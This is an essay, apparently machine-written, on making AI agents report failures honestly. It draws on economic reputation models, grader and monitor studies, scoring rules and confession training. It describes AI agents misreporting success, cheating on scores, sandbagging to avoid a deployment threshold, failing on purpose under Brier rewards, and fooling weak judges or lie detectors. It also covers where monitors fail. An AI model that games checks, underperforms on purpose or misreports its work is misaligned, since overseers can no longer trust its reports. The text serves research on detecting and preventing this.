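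A developer could test the effect of training by training two copies of an agent with simulated users who pay for each task. The users would remember failures for one copy and forget them for the other. The developer could then ask both copies how confident they are of succeeding at new tasks, without mentioning fees or reputation. If only the copy with forgetful users exaggerated its confidence, reputation would have restrained the other. If both exaggerated more than the original model, the fee would be the more likely cause.

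### Advice that prevents a test

An agent in the Confidence Game loses a fee whenever the user turns it down, but an adviser who cares only about her reputation may prefer the client to do nothing, because the client then never learns whether she was right. *Avoiding Judgement by Recommending Inaction* (Camara and Dupuis, 2019) gives the example of an analyst who advises against investing in a start-up. If the start-up isn't funded, no one finds out whether it would have made money.

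Suppose the start-up has a 40% chance of success before the analyst studies it, and her private evidence points the right way 75% of the time. If the evidence is good, the chance rises to 67%. If she recommends investing and the client does, he will see whether she was right. If she advises against it and he agrees, he can judge her only by how likely her advice seems to have been right. He assumes she saw bad evidence, so he puts the chance of failure at 82%. Even when her evidence is good, she expects to look better with that untested advice than after recommending a company with a 67% chance of success, so she advises against a company that she thinks will probably succeed.

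If the result always became known, she would report honestly on any company whose initial chance of success was between 25% and 75%, as in Ottaviani and Sørensen's model. When only favourable advice leads to a test, she is honest only if that chance is between 50% and 75%. New companies and products with poor initial odds therefore cannot get a credible recommendation, even when the evidence favours them.

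A better reputation can make this worse. Suppose the client invests unless he thinks the chance of success is below 25%. If an analyst who is right 65% of the time advises against the start-up, he still puts the chance at 26% and invests. The outcome will show whether she was right whatever she says, so she gains nothing by hiding good evidence. The same advice from the analyst who is right 75% of the time lowers his estimate to 18%, and he doesn't invest. She can therefore avoid being tested by advising against the start-up, so he can't trust her advice. Camara and Dupuis call this the guru effect.

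Adding a second analyst helps if the first could prevent the test alone, because the second might persuade the client to invest. If neither could prevent the test alone, adding a second makes honesty harder, because two unfavourable opinions together might stop the investment.

An AI agent can avoid a test in the same way by saying that a task is impossible. Whether this benefits the agent depends on how it is rewarded. An agent paid a fee for every task has an incentive to take on too much, while one ranked by its success rate on the tasks it accepts has an incentive to decline doubtful ones. A developer can weaken the incentive to decline with Levitt and Snyder's remedy of letting a random sample of the doubtful tasks go ahead.

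### When a good agent tries not to look bad

Reputation can also do harm when the agent wants exactly what the user wants. In *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003), a mechanic's wish to look good can destroy the whole value of his business. Wolitzky (2024) sets out the argument in *Reputation in Markets*, another lecture from his MIT course.

A series of motorists each decide whether to hire the same mechanic. Each car needs either a tune-up or a new engine, with equal probability, and only the mechanic can tell which. A good mechanic wants to do the right repair, but a bad one replaces every engine. The right repair is worth 1 to the motorist, and the wrong one is worth −2. Later motorists can see which repairs he has made but not whether the cars needed them.

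Suppose motorists would stop hiring a mechanic who had replaced 100 engines in a row. After 99, a good mechanic whose next customer needs an engine has a reason to do a tune-up instead, because only good mechanics do tune-ups. The customer foresees this and doesn't hire him. But then 99 replacements are already enough to end his business, so he has the same temptation after 98, and so on back to the first customer. The argument works even if bad mechanics are very rare.

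The result requires the mechanic to be patient. With these payoffs, he must value each job at more than three quarters of the one before. If we assume that motorists always hire a mechanic they know to be good, a mechanic this patient never gets any work. Without that assumption, he may sometimes get work, but the value of the arrangement to him and his customers shrinks towards zero as he becomes more patient.

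Agents that admit failure could face a similar problem. Suppose users suspect that some lazy agents call every difficult task impossible, and users can't check these claims. An agent that has already reported several impossible tasks that week finds that it can't repair the hanging plugin. It may deliver a patch that hides the symptom, to show that it isn't lazy. Users who expect this will stop trusting its successes, even though it would have preferred to tell them the truth. The parallel is weaker if users soon discover that the patch doesn't work, because the mechanic's customers don't find out whether he did the right repair.

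Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is reputation bad?*, trace the result to two conditions. Customers must be free to stay away, and anything the mechanic could do to attract them must risk looking like the work of a bad one. It helps if enough mechanics always do the right repair without regard to reputation. With the payoffs above, motorists will always hire if they think more than a third of mechanics are like this. If there are only a few, an ordinary good mechanic still needs to show that he isn't a bad one. So a developer who trains an agent to report honestly, whatever the effect on its reputation, must also convince many users that it has done so.

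Ely and Välimäki show that the parties can also avoid the loss if they all have long-run objectives. Unlike a one-off customer, a company that expects to use an agent for years can accept some doubtful early jobs to learn about it. Showing customers only recent history helps less. According to *Bad Reputation Under Bounded And Fading Memory*, the problem persists if they can see a long stretch of that history. If they see only a short stretch, the problem disappears, but only because they then learn too little from the record to change their decisions.

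### Two chatbots and one rater

Competition does more for honesty in Hörner and Onuchic's model of two chatbots, one informed and one not, but the model relies on strong assumptions. It assumes that both chatbots know which of them is informed, that the rater already has a rough idea of the answer, and that she must pick one of the chatbots.

Suppose the answer is equally likely to be any number from −1 to 1, and the rater's own estimate is off by at most 0.5. If one chatbot's answer is more than 0.5 from her estimate, she knows it is wrong and picks the other. If the uninformed chatbot guesses 0, its answer falls within 0.5 of her estimate half the time, compared with a quarter of the time if it guesses 1. If she tossed a coin whenever both answers were plausible, a guess of 0 would win 25% of the time and a guess of 1 only 12.5%. The uninformed chatbot would therefore guess near the middle.

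The rater can remove this advantage by favouring the more extreme answer when both are plausible. If a plausible guess of 0 wins 42% of the time and a plausible guess of 1 wins 83%, each wins about 21% of the time overall. The uninformed chatbot then has no reason to prefer guesses near the middle and can spread them as widely as the true answers. Two plausible answers are then equally likely to be true, so the rater loses no accuracy by favouring the more extreme one. The informed chatbot does best by telling the truth, since the true answer is always plausible and a false one might not be. The rater picks its answer 79% of the time.

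The rater does not have to promise any of this beforehand, and no rule she could commit to would raise the 79%. This differs from Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, where the expert's reward is the evaluator's opinion, so two equally credible experts must receive the same reward. Here the reward depends on whom the rater picks, and she can pick either of two equally credible chatbots. The result also holds when both chatbots are imperfectly informed, as long as the weaker one's information is just a noisier version of the stronger one's.

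Real raters may not break ties this way, and the preference for agreeable answers that Anthropic found would give safe answers their advantage back. In ordinary training, both answers also often come from the same model, so both or neither may be informed. Existing reputations matter too. If the rater thinks one chatbot has a 60% chance of being the informed one, that chatbot will keep its guesses within the middle two thirds of the range when it doesn't know the answer. Hörner and Onuchic therefore predict that chatbots with better reputations will make safer-sounding errors.

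Competition makes the informed chatbot honest, but the uninformed one always invents an answer, because the rater would choose its rival if it admitted ignorance. An agent that has failed its task has the same incentive to make something up if a rater compares its report with one from an agent that succeeded. The rater could do better if she could reject both chatbots and commit to a rule in advance. She could then get them to reveal which one is informed, since both know.

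## Letting the evaluator see the work as well as the result

The customers and raters in these models see what an agent reports and sometimes how the work turned out, but not how the agent did it. A developer usually has a log of every command and can let the grader read it, but this may not help. *The Wrong Kind of Transparency* (Prat, 2005) showed that an evaluator gains by seeing the consequences of a decision but may lose by seeing the decision itself. An expert who knows that the evaluator will see her choice may ignore her own evidence and choose what people expect of an able expert.

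### The impressive diagnosis

In Prat's model, an agent chooses between two actions, only one of which is right. It has private evidence about which one, and more able agents have better evidence. Neither the agent nor the evaluator knows how able the agent is. The agent's payoff is the evaluator's final probability that the agent is able.

Prat's numerical example fits the hanging plugin. Suppose the cause is equally likely to be a timing fault or a wrong setting, and the agent has time to try one repair. Half the agents are able. An able agent always recognises a timing fault, but when the cause is a wrong setting, its evidence is equally likely to point to either cause. The other agents' evidence is equally likely to point to either cause in both cases.

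If the evaluator sees only whether the plugin starts, the agent does best by following its evidence. The probability that the agent is able rises to 3/5 if the plugin works and falls to 1/3 if it hangs. (Prat mistakenly prints 2/5 for the second figure, but this does not affect the argument.) The repair works 5/8 of the time.

Now suppose the evaluator also sees which repair the agent tried. If she expects agents to follow their evidence, she will put the probability that this one is able at:

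| The agent repairs | The cause was timing | The cause was a setting |
|---|---|---|
| the timing | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| the setting | 0 | 1/2 |

Trying the timing repair never makes an agent look worse than changing a setting, and sometimes makes it look better. An agent whose evidence points to a setting has a two-thirds chance of fixing the plugin if it follows that evidence, but its average standing will be 0.33. If it tries the timing repair instead, its chance of success falls to one third, but its average standing rises to 0.56. So every agent tries the timing repair, only half the repairs work, and the evaluator learns nothing about any agent's ability.

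Seeing what agents chose can help the evaluator judge them better. This would happen if able agents also recognised a wrong setting at least 75% of the time, because choosing the setting would then no longer look so bad and agents would follow their evidence.

How reliably the evaluator learns the result also matters, because only the risk of a visible failure deters an agent from the impressive choice. In the example, an evaluator who always learns the result can inspect the choice in about 29% of cases, picked at random, before agents start to ignore their evidence. If she learns the result only half the time, the limit is about 15%. Prat proves that the limit never falls as results become easier to observe. Graders with weak tests, who have the most reason to read the log, may therefore be able to read it least often before agents start to ignore their evidence.

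An employer would find it hard to keep a promise not to look at a worker's choices, since she always gains by looking once the work is done. A trainer can keep that promise by leaving the agent's choices out of what the grader receives.

### Transcripts at the Federal Reserve

The US Federal Reserve provided an unusual test of these ideas. Its Federal Open Market Committee sets interest rates, and since the 1970s staff had taped its meetings to help them write the minutes. Members believed that the staff erased the tapes afterward. In October 1993, amid pressure from Congress, most members learned that the archives held nearly complete transcripts. The Federal Reserve agreed to publish these after a five-year delay, and later agreed to do the same for all future transcripts. Its chairman, Alan Greenspan, had warned that publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

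*Publicity of debate and the incentive to dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2004) examined whether members voiced disagreement with Greenspan's proposals. In a later summary covering 1989 to 1997, Meade and Stasavage report that members voiced disagreement less often after the change, even allowing for the state of the economy. Their analysis found no change in formal votes, which the Federal Reserve had always published.

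Swank, Swank and Visser (2006) report in *Transparency and Pre-meetings* that voting members voiced dissent in 48 of 325 cases (15%) from 1989 to 1992 and in 27 of 320 (8%) from 1994 to 1997. Dissenting votes also fell, from 35 to 13, which would be surprising if publication had only made members more careful about what they said. Swank and colleagues suggest that the real debate moved to private conversations before the meeting, which could explain both declines. Voiced dissent fell from 17 to 5 among the governors, who work alongside the chairman in Washington, but only from 31 to 22 among the regional bank presidents, who did not take part in the governors' pre-meeting discussions.

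In *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC*, Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) looked for a benefit of transparency as well as a cost. Holmström's model predicts that people work harder when others can judge their output more precisely. Hansen and colleagues used software to measure what members talked about in the four years before and after the change. In the policy debate, members asked 29% fewer questions and made 16% fewer statements after the change, but cited 45% more numbers.

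Changes in the economy or in how staff edited the transcripts might explain some of this, so they also compared newcomers with veterans. Newcomers have more to prove, so publication should affect them more. The table shows how newcomers' behaviour changed compared with that of colleagues who had 20 more years at the Federal Reserve, as a percentage of the earlier average.

| Measure | Discussion of the economy | Debate on policy |
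|---|---|---|
| Numbers cited | +48% | +78% |
| Questions asked | no clear change | −52% |
| Statements made | no clear change | −34% |
| Estimated probability of not dissenting | not measured | +3.5% |

Newcomers also covered a wider range of topics in the discussion of the economy, which members prepare for weeks ahead. They covered a narrower range in the policy debate, where they had to respond to Greenspan's proposal. They seem to have prepared better but argued less. The preparation may have mattered more, because the topics newcomers raised became better predictors of what their colleagues, including Greenspan, discussed at the next meeting.

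Hansen and colleagues acknowledge that influence over topics does not prove that decisions improved. Citing numbers may also partly be a way to look prepared. The evidence of conformity depends on the measure used. When Hansen and colleagues applied the same comparison to Meade and Stasavage's record of voiced dissent, they found no significant effect.

The Bank of England is a possible model. Its Monetary Policy Committee debates freely on one day and reads prepared statements on the next, and the Bank publishes transcripts of the second day only. A developer could similarly let an agent explore without grading its false starts, then grade the report and the evidence for it.

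### Checking the report against the log

Prat's agent ignores its evidence because the evaluator uses its choice to judge its ability. Suppose the evaluator instead uses the log only to check whether the final report is true. The agent then passes whether it repaired the setting or the timing, as long as it reports the repair it made. Both repairs earn the same reward, so the agent has no reason to prefer the impressive one. It loses reward only if its report does not match the log, for example if it claims to have started the plugin in OpenCode but ran only a mock client. OverclaimBench similarly checks a claim of full review against the files an agent opened.

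Under the claim-or-admit rule, such a check raises the chance that the grader catches a false claim, so smaller rewards and penalties are enough to make admitting failure worthwhile.

However, the agent partly controls what the log contains. If the grader rejects only claims that the log contradicts, an agent can protect itself by never running the test that would fail. The grader should therefore accept a claim only if the log contains evidence for it. Even then, an honest report of lazy work passes the check, so the reward for the task still has to depend on results.

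A grader can also start judging how competent the work looks instead of checking the report. Advani's judging models, for example, tended to treat a long, complicated sequence of commands as a sign of success. Training with such a judge would probably teach an agent to issue more commands.

### Rewards for intermediate steps

Developers can use the log during training to reward each step separately, an approach called process supervision. The early results came from mathematics. In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback* (2022), Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind found that rewarding only final answers produced about as many correct answers as feedback on each step. But they needed feedback on the steps, or a reward model that imitated it, to make the reasoning behind those answers reliable. In *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI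 trained models to pick the best of many solutions to harder problems. A model trained on people's judgements of each step picked a correct solution 78% of the time, compared with 72% for one trained only on final answers.

In mathematics, a grader can often say whether a step is correct, so these rewards mostly checked correctness. Other work is harder to divide into steps. DeepSeek's developers reported in January 2025 that they had tried and abandoned step rewards for R1, because steps were hard to define and judge, and using a model to judge them encouraged gaming. In debugging, a failed experiment can be the most useful step if it rules out a cause. A judge that rewards steps for resembling typical good debugging would push agents towards the timing repair in Prat's example.

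Step rewards are safer when they depend on a fact that the trainer can check. Trinh and colleagues' reward for clarifying questions worked this way, so the agent could not earn it just by sounding curious. When the steps are a model's written reasoning, rewarding how it looks risks making it less informative about what the model is doing.

### Graders that read the transcript

Access to the log helps only if the grader can use it. *MCAIR* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested whether two judging models could detect false success reports by three small open-weight agents. Many of the tasks came from Guo and colleagues' set, in which an obstacle prevents the agent from doing what the user asked. The judges always saw the task and the relevant files. The table shows how often each judge rated a false success report as more suspicious than a faithful one, averaged over the three agents. Guessing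 would score 50%.

| What the judge also sees | GPT-4o-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|
| The final report only | 79% | 78% |
| The report and the last 30% of the log | 80% | 83% |
| The report and the whole log | 77% | 83% |

The log helped DeepSeek-V3.2 but not GPT-4o-mini, which did slightly worse when given the full log. Xu and colleagues suspect that earlier errors and drafts distract the judge from the evidence near the end. Longer logs could make this worse. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) cites work by Martin and Roger in which leading models missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity.

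A grader that reads the log also has to tell cheating from honest failure, and Kezendirane's November 2026 study tests this. An agent had to match orders with delivery records. It could see its score, which was the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. It could cheat by marking an order complete without evidence or by removing unfinished orders from the list. But an honest agent could also get a perfect score for poor work if it recorded wrong quantities that it believed were right. To separate these cases, Kezendirane replayed each attempt, undid the suspect action and checked whether the score fell.

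A small agent, Llama 3.1 8B, used one of the two cheats in 14 of its 60 attempts and failed honestly in 35. The monitors in the table received the full log and a list of the changes each action made.

| Monitor | Cheating attempts flagged, of 14 | Honest failures flagged, of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to look for anything that raises the score without real progress | 4 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to look only for the two cheats | 13 | 20 |
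| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, told to look for anything that raises the score without real progress | 9 | 1 |
| A program with one rule for each cheat | 14 | 1 |

Changing the instructions for the Llama monitor mostly traded missed cheats for false alarms. In training, those false alarms would penalize agents that failed honestly. If a trainer gave 0.2 for an admitted failure but deducted 1 for every flag, an agent that admitted failure would lose 0.37 on average under the Llama monitor that flagged 20 of the 35 admitted failures. With Gemini as the monitor, the agent would still gain 0.17 on average.

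Gemini did worse with a cheat that no instructions mentioned, in which the agent added orders nobody had asked for and completed them to raise its score. It flagged none of 25 scripted examples, although it mentioned the extra orders in most of its explanations. When Llama saw the log without the list of changes, it flagged all 25 examples and none of 25 similar honest failures. But in every explanation it wrongly claimed that the agent had removed required orders, so a reviewer who relied on those explanations would look for something that had not happened.

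The study has only 14 cheating attempts, all on one artificial task, and stronger monitors may do better. It suggests using fixed rules for known cheats and testing a judging model on unfamiliar ones before trusting it as a grader. The monitor must also see the work. Kezendirane cites an October 2026 test by the evaluation group METR of OpenAI's internal monitoring, which found that coverage can fail.

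### Reading the agent's internal activity

Confident wording can mislead a judge that reads the report, so Xu and colleagues trained a probe like the one in Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments for each of the three agents. The probe used the agent's internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes text. For each attempt, it combined the activations at the first step, the last few steps before the report and the step that produced the report. Xu and colleagues labelled 3,210 attempts as faithful or not, counting an admitted failure as faithful, then trained each probe on some of its agent's attempts and tested it on others.

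On tasks it had not seen, the probe ranked a false success report as riskier than a faithful one 91% to 93% of the time, depending on the agent. The best judge did so 83% to 84% of the time. The probe also gave higher risk scores to attempts that would end in a false report while the agent was still working. Its rankings were still right about 90% of the time or more when the agent's instructions differed from those in the training data, but it needed some labelled examples to adapt to new kinds of task. Some of the faithful attempts were on tasks without any obstacle, so the probe may partly have learned to recognise tasks that were going wrong rather than false reports.

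Xu and colleagues then used the probe to trigger a correction. When the estimated risk passed 50%, the system prompted the agent to check its claims against what it had done and revise its report if necessary.

| Agent and instructions | False success reports without correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, urged not to give up | 80.9% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3-8B, asked to report limitations | 33.1% | 9.8% |
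| Gemma3-12B, urged not to give up | 57.9% | 18.4% |
| Gemma3-12B, asked to report limitations | 37.7% | 14.0% |

The comparison agents were not asked to check their reports, so asking every agent to do so might have achieved part of the improvement without a probe. The method also requires access to the model's activations, which developers have but users of commercial agents usually do not.

It is safer for a developer to use the probe to choose which reports a person or a stronger grader should check against the log than to use its score as a training reward. Training on the score would reward the agent for any change that lowers it, including one that hides the signal but leaves the false reports in place.

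## Scoring the report separately from the task

Checking a report against the log catches claims that the log contradicts. A trainer can also ask the agent how likely its work is to be correct, then score that answer separately by comparing it with the result. The choice of scoring rule matters because some obvious rules reward exaggeration.

### Why the truth can earn the most

If the agent only has to say "success" or "failure" and earns 1 for a correct report, it does best to say "success" whenever p, the probability that its work is correct, is above one half. A user then can't tell a repair that is 51% likely to work from one that is 99% likely to work.

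Asking for a probability, q, does not help if the penalty is the plain distance between q and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. The average penalty is then

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + (1 − 2p)q,

which keeps falling as q rises if p is above one half. An agent that is 60% sure does best to say 100%.

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for checking forecasts, squares the distance. The average penalty becomes

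p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The agent's statement affects only the last term, which is zero when q equals p and positive otherwise. An agent that is 60% sure has an average penalty of 0.24 if it says 60% and 0.40 if it says 100%. A scoring rule is called proper if stating the true probability gives the best average score. The logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability the agent gave to what actually happened, is also proper. Its penalty for misplaced certainty has no upper limit.

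### Where the guarantee fails

The proof treats p as fixed, but an agent that does the work can change p. If it fails on purpose and states a probability of 0%, its Brier penalty is zero. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) trained a three-billion-parameter model to answer questions with the Brier score as its only reward. The model's accuracy fell to 0.03% or less on every set of questions. A model trained this way may answer "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

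*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) prevents this by adding 1 to the score for a correct answer. A truthful model with probability p of being right then scores p − p(1 − p), or p², on average, so it gains by raising p. But if the trainer doubles the Brier penalty, a truthful model scores p(2p − 1) on average. This is negative when p is below one half, so the model scores higher on hard questions by failing deliberately. Tan and colleagues tried this on questions with some of the source material removed. Accuracy on the hardest ones was 9.6%, compared with 21.0% for a model rewarded only for correct answers. Accuracy fell to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems but hardly changed on two other sets of questions, so this training does not always teach a model to fail deliberately.

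The guarantee can also fail if the agent gains from how someone acts on its forecast, such as when stating high confidence wins it work. The Brier score barely penalizes small departures from the truth, so a small gain can outweigh the penalty. Suppose a user gives the agent any job it says it has at least a 60% chance of completing, and the agent thinks its chance is 50%. Saying 60% adds only 0.01 to its average Brier penalty, so any fee above 0.01 makes the exaggeration worthwhile.

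Finally, the forecast may change the result. Suppose the agent has a 30% chance of repairing the plugin alone and a 90% chance with help, and the user helps if the stated chance is below 40%. If the agent truthfully says 30%, the user helps, the repair will probably work, and the agent's average penalty is 0.45. If it says 40%, the user doesn't help and the average penalty is 0.22. A reward for the repair itself would give the agent a reason to want help, but the agent would then say 39% instead of 30% to lower its penalty. A trainer can avoid this by letting the attempt finish before anyone acts on the forecast, which is also Levitt and Snyder's condition for getting a warning at no cost.

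### Training models to state their confidence

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used another method to remove the incentive to fail. The model first answered a question. The researchers then held that answer fixed and had the model state its confidence from 0 to 10. The reward depended only on the logarithmic score of that confidence. Damani and colleagues instead trained the answer and the confidence together, using the correctness reward minus the Brier penalty.

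The table shows calibration error, the average gap, in percentage points, between how confident a model is and how often it is right. The baseline is the untrained model for Bani-Harouni and colleagues, and a model trained only on correctness for Damani and colleagues.

| Study and test questions | Calibration error, comparison model | Calibration error, with the score | Accuracy, comparison model | Accuracy, with the score |
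|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bani-Harouni, general knowledge | 35 | 2 | 63.1% | 63.1% |
| Bani-Harouni, medical exam (not in training) | 45 | 11 | 50.7% | 51.6% |
| Bani-Harouni, common sense (not in training) | 28 | 29 | 68.6% | 71.6% |
| Damani, questions on several texts | 37 | 3 | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| Damani, mathematics | 26 | 10 | 72.9% | 72.7% |
| Damani, six other sets (not in training) | 46 | 21 | 53.9% | 56.2% |

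The score made the models much better calibrated with almost no loss of accuracy, but the improvement carried over only partly to unfamiliar questions. The model in the last row had a calibration error of 40 before any training, so training on correctness alone had made its calibration worse.

A model can have a low calibration error without showing which answers to check. For example, a model that is right 63% of the time would have one if it assigned 63% confidence to every answer. Bani-Harouni and colleagues' model gave a right answer more confidence than a wrong one in 86% of random pairs, up from 59%.

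The reward accounted for most of the gain in calibration in Damani and colleagues' experiment. Asking the model trained on correctness to reason about its uncertainty reduced its calibration error from 37 to 34. The model trained with the Brier term had an error of 9 even without that reasoning.

Tan and colleagues show that this reward is closely related to the penalties for wrong answers that Kalai and colleagues proposed. Each of those penalties suits one confidence threshold, t. If a trainer adds up the rewards for all thresholds below the model's stated confidence, weighting each by 2(1 − t), the total equals the correctness reward minus the Brier penalty. The user therefore does not have to state a threshold in advance. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward but also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning.

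These experiments used models with at most nine billion parameters and questions with known answers. An agent's grader may miss faults, and the agent will then learn to predict the grader's verdict instead of whether its work is correct. If half of its attempts are correct and the grader catches 60% of the faulty ones, 70% will pass, and the agent will earn the most reward by stating 70% confidence. Users also can't learn what went wrong from a confidence figure alone. An agent that reports 30% confidence in the plugin might have seen it hang or might never have started it.

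### How confessions work

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes training a version of GPT-5 Thinking to write confessions. A confession is an account of an answer's shortcomings, and it is rewarded separately from the answer.

The model first answers the user, and the usual grader scores the answer on criteria such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. A system message then asks for a confession. The model must list every explicit and implicit instruction its answer should have followed, assess whether it followed each one, and mention any uncertainties or difficult judgement calls. A separate judging model scores the confession for completeness and accuracy. That score affects only the reward for the confession, so the model keeps its reward for the answer even if it admits to cheating.

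The judge does not need advance information about whether the answer broke an instruction, so a developer can request confessions during ordinary training tasks as well as in tests built to catch misbehaviour.

OpenAI tested the model on tasks that differed from those in its training and that tend to provoke scheming, cheating on tests, disobeying instructions or making up facts. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess it 4.4% of the time. That figure appears to be a share of all answers, including those that broke no instruction. If the model broke an instruction in 20% of its answers, for example, it would have left 22% of its violations unconfessed. eWeek's *OpenAI Unveils 'Confessions' Method to Make AI Models Honest* adds that in some tests of cheating, the model confessed nearly 90% of its violations.

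*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that used a somewhat improved version of the training, examined the content of the confessions. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to state plainly that it had broken an instruction and less likely to say it was unsure whether it had misbehaved. Training changed little when the model had behaved well.

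Most of the tests showed this improvement, but results appeared to get worse on one test of sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The model had read that developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. It often admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say it had done so to avoid exceeding that limit. Barak and colleagues consider most of these cases borderline. The admission would be enough for a user who wants to know whether the work is right, but a developer would also want to know the reason.

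### What an admission costs

When the grader in the claim-or-admit rule catches 60% of faults, a false claim earns 0.4 on average and an unrewarded admission earns nothing. An agent asked for a confession has already submitted its claim of success, so it gets the 0.4 on average whatever it confesses. The confession affects only the reward from the confession judge. If that judge accepts 90% of honest confessions and 40% of false denials, confessing earns 0.5 more on average than denying.

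A training program can leave a model's confession out of the reward for the task. An employer would struggle to do the same, because an admission would still lower her opinion of the employee. Barak and colleagues compare the arrangement to an anonymous tip line that lets the model report itself and keep what it gained.

The argument holds even if the model can sometimes fool the judge. Barak and colleagues give the example of a model with a 10% chance of solving a coding problem honestly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so it does better to cheat. Even if it also has a 50% chance of fooling the confession judge, it does better to confess as long as the judge accepts an honest confession more than half the time. This is likely when the model can point to the line of code where it cheated, because checking one named fault is easier than searching for all possible faults.

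OpenAI tested this by using the same weak judge to score both the answers and the confessions. In one task, the model had to write a letter from a chef trying a new sport, alternating sentences of 12 and 18 words. The judge was bad at counting, and the model learned to write "(12)" or "(18)" after sentences of other lengths. The judge therefore missed more and more bad answers as training went on. But the confessions became more accurate, and by the end the model admitted nearly every failure. For example, it confessed that the first sentence of the chef's letter did not appear to have 12 words.

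The drawback of this arrangement is that cheating still earns reward. Training can reinforce both a false success report and the confession to it. OpenAI acknowledges that confessions reveal bad behaviour but do not prevent it.

### Ways the cost can return

Developers will want to act on what they learn from confessions. If they reduce the task reward after each admission, the agent again loses reward by confessing. In the example above, a deduction of more than 0.5 would make denial the better choice.

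Choosing between models can have the same effect more slowly. Suppose two versions of a model both break instructions in 20% of tasks. One confesses 95% of its violations and the other confesses half, so a developer sees confessions in 19% and 10% of tasks. If she picks the version that seems to misbehave less, she will keep the one that hides more violations. She can avoid this mistake by planting known violations and comparing how many each version confesses.

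Repairing a faulty grader after a model confesses to exploiting it is less risky. A model that only responds to its current rewards will not hide the exploit to keep earning reward from it, although a model that reasons about its own training might.

A judge that accepts false denials more often than honest confessions would reverse the incentive. This is most likely where failure is hard to prove, as in a research summary that slants its evidence. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) studied a related danger, that of using a lie detector's verdicts in training. Models became more honest when the detector caught a high share of lies and training kept them close to their original behaviour, but under other conditions they could learn to evade the detector. Confessions may be safer because the judge rewards an easy admission instead of penalizing the original lie, but the models in OpenAI's experiments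 may not have been trying very hard to fool the judge.

The judge might also accept admissions too easily, and the model would then learn to confess to things it had not done. Bottman and Oblomkov saw a similar side effect when they set the reward for reporting bugs too high, but not when an honest report received, on average, only twice the reward of a false "correct". A trainer should therefore check how often a model confesses after good work.

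No reward can make an agent admit a failure it has not noticed. OpenAI found that nearly all missed confessions came from genuine confusion, because the instructions were ambiguous or the model did not realise it had made a mistake. On OverclaimBench, an agent that has lost track of which files it opened might sincerely report that it has nothing to confess. Listing every instruction could prompt it to check, much as a required status line did in Sethi and colleagues' experiment. However, Barak and colleagues warn that a model may answer a confession's questions honestly and still not reveal problems nobody thought to ask about.

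For that reason they see confessions as a complement to monitoring a model's written reasoning. In their first comparison, a monitor that read the confession often did worse than one that read the reasoning, but the confession sometimes helped. Many of these tests looked for the influence of a hint or a bias, which a confession is not designed to report.

### Does the training make models more honest?

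An Anthropic researcher who compared several kinds of self-report training has questioned whether better confessions mean greater honesty. OpenAI's model already confessed quite well before the training, and its developers found no cases, before or after, in which it deliberately left out its misbehaviour. The training may therefore have taught it to be more thorough. That is still useful, but it does not show that the method would work on a model that deliberately hides its misbehaviour.

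The weak-judge experiment comes closer to testing this, since the model was learning to deceive the judge in its main answer. But OpenAI did not train a second copy on the same task without confessions. Its researchers expect such a copy would not have become better at confessing. The critic suspects it might have improved, because a model that learns to cheat may also get better at recognising cheating.

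Another experiment did begin with a model that lied. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations about school-level facts. The model answered correctly in half of them and incorrectly in the rest. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model always replied honestly. After this training, the researchers gave it long tasks with instructions it was told to keep confidential, such as booking only American Airlines flights even when they cost far more. They then asked it about those instructions.

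The original GPT-4.1 never admitted to a secret objective, while the trained model almost always did and made false admissions at most 1% of the time. The trained model revealed between 28% and 100% of the details, depending on the task. Asking directly about a hidden objective worked better than asking whether it had done anything harmful. The secret objectives were instructions in the prompt, so the result may not extend to objectives that a model acquires in training.

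Training a model to admit mistakes about school subjects carries over surprisingly far. But when the researchers left out the training that taught the model to give wrong answers, the honest replies alone reportedly had almost no effect, because GPT-4.1 already answered such questions honestly. The critic concludes that self-report training works mainly when it uses cases where the model would otherwise have lied.

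Anthropic's experiments in 2025 support this. Training models to answer honestly in ordinary conversation raised average honesty from 27% to 52% across five unfamiliar tests, three of which used models that had learned to lie. The researchers also tried to create a special section of the answer where the model would always be honest, roughly what a confession is meant to be, but it did no better than the ordinary training. *AI safety at the frontier*, a review of recent papers, concluded that "none of the methods seem like a real success".

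These tests are hard to interpret because researchers often create lying models by training them to make false statements. *Did you lie* points out that a model trained to claim that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. For most of the seven families of such models it examined, it found only limited evidence that the model held the belief it was supposed to be lying about. A good confession method could fail on a model that doesn't hold that belief.

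A different design separates the honest reviewer from the model that does the work. *Split Personality Training* (Dietz, 2026) describes an "honest persona" that detected cheating with 96% accuracy in a model that Anthropic had trained to resist detection. Developers store the persona in a small set of additional weights and switch them off while the main model works. The paper notes that training the persona therefore cannot harm the main model's performance, whereas confession training changes the weights that the model uses for everything. But training the persona also cannot make the main model's own reports more honest.

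### Honesty without a request

A user usually reads only the final report, so it matters whether a model that confesses when asked also becomes more candid when nobody asks. The evidence so far is discouraging. OpenAI's model sometimes hid bad behaviour in its main answer and then admitted it in the confession. Li and colleagues' model carried out its secret instructions as often as before and was no easier for a monitor to catch.

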